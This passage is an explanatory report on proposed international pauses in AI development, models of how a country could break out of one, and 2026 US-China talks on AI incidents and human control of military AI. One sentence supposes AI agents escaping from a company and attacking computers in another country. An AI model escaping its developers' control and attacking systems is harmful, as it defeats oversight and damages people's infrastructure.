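During the pause, both countries declare their computing power. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and researchers work openly. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, calls a joint system of AI regulation its linchpin. Companies in several countries would advance slowly together, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If that worked, nobody would get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, and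 the lull would last for years by design.

Semafor reports that the plan drew criticism from people who want faster progress and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. The problem for supporters of a slowdown is that a five-year pause is much longer than any that holds in Gan's examples. According to his equations, if monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would be worthwhile for about three years of such a pause. After four years, the follower could catch up in about two months, and deterring it would take about six times as much monitoring as at the start.

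Gan's figures do not apply directly to Plan A because the countries he models pause when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while those in Plan A wait until AI matches top experts. In his model, the same chips do research about ten times as fast at that later stage, which would make a breakout quicker. But Plan A gives the countries six years to build an inspection system before the pause begins, and advanced AI might make inspections much cheaper. Limiting the growth of computing power would also help.

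In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping earlier. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using today's AI. Stopping earlier would leave cheaters with weaker AI to help them. However, governments would have to give up the benefits of better AI before they had seen much of the danger.

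*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* instead recommends cooperating later. It assumes that governments will keep competing for now and recommends that they prepare plans for cooperation, which they could adopt once the danger becomes obvious. By then AI might help negotiate an agreement, build verification systems and mass-produce defensive weapons. Waiting is politically easier than an early pause, but it is risky because countries would have more chips by then and less time to respond to a breakout. A leader that could build defences quickly might also prefer to build them alone and become dominant.

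### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI under this arrangement in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government writes "AI". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

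Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help with verification, since an agreement to stop at a certain level of capability requires a common way to measure it. The incident channel might prevent a misunderstanding if AI agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other. It would not reveal a breakout, because a cheating government would have no reason to report one.

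Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to let AI launch a major military operation without human involvement. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

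The agreement might slow the adoption of autonomous weapons if both armies followed it, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said it would not affect their competition, and the United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. Trump's position is unclear. According to a Fox News report cited by Mint, he said both he and Xi want regulations, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

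As of December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had announced a limit on AI development, a declaration of its chips or inspections. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce was set to run until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
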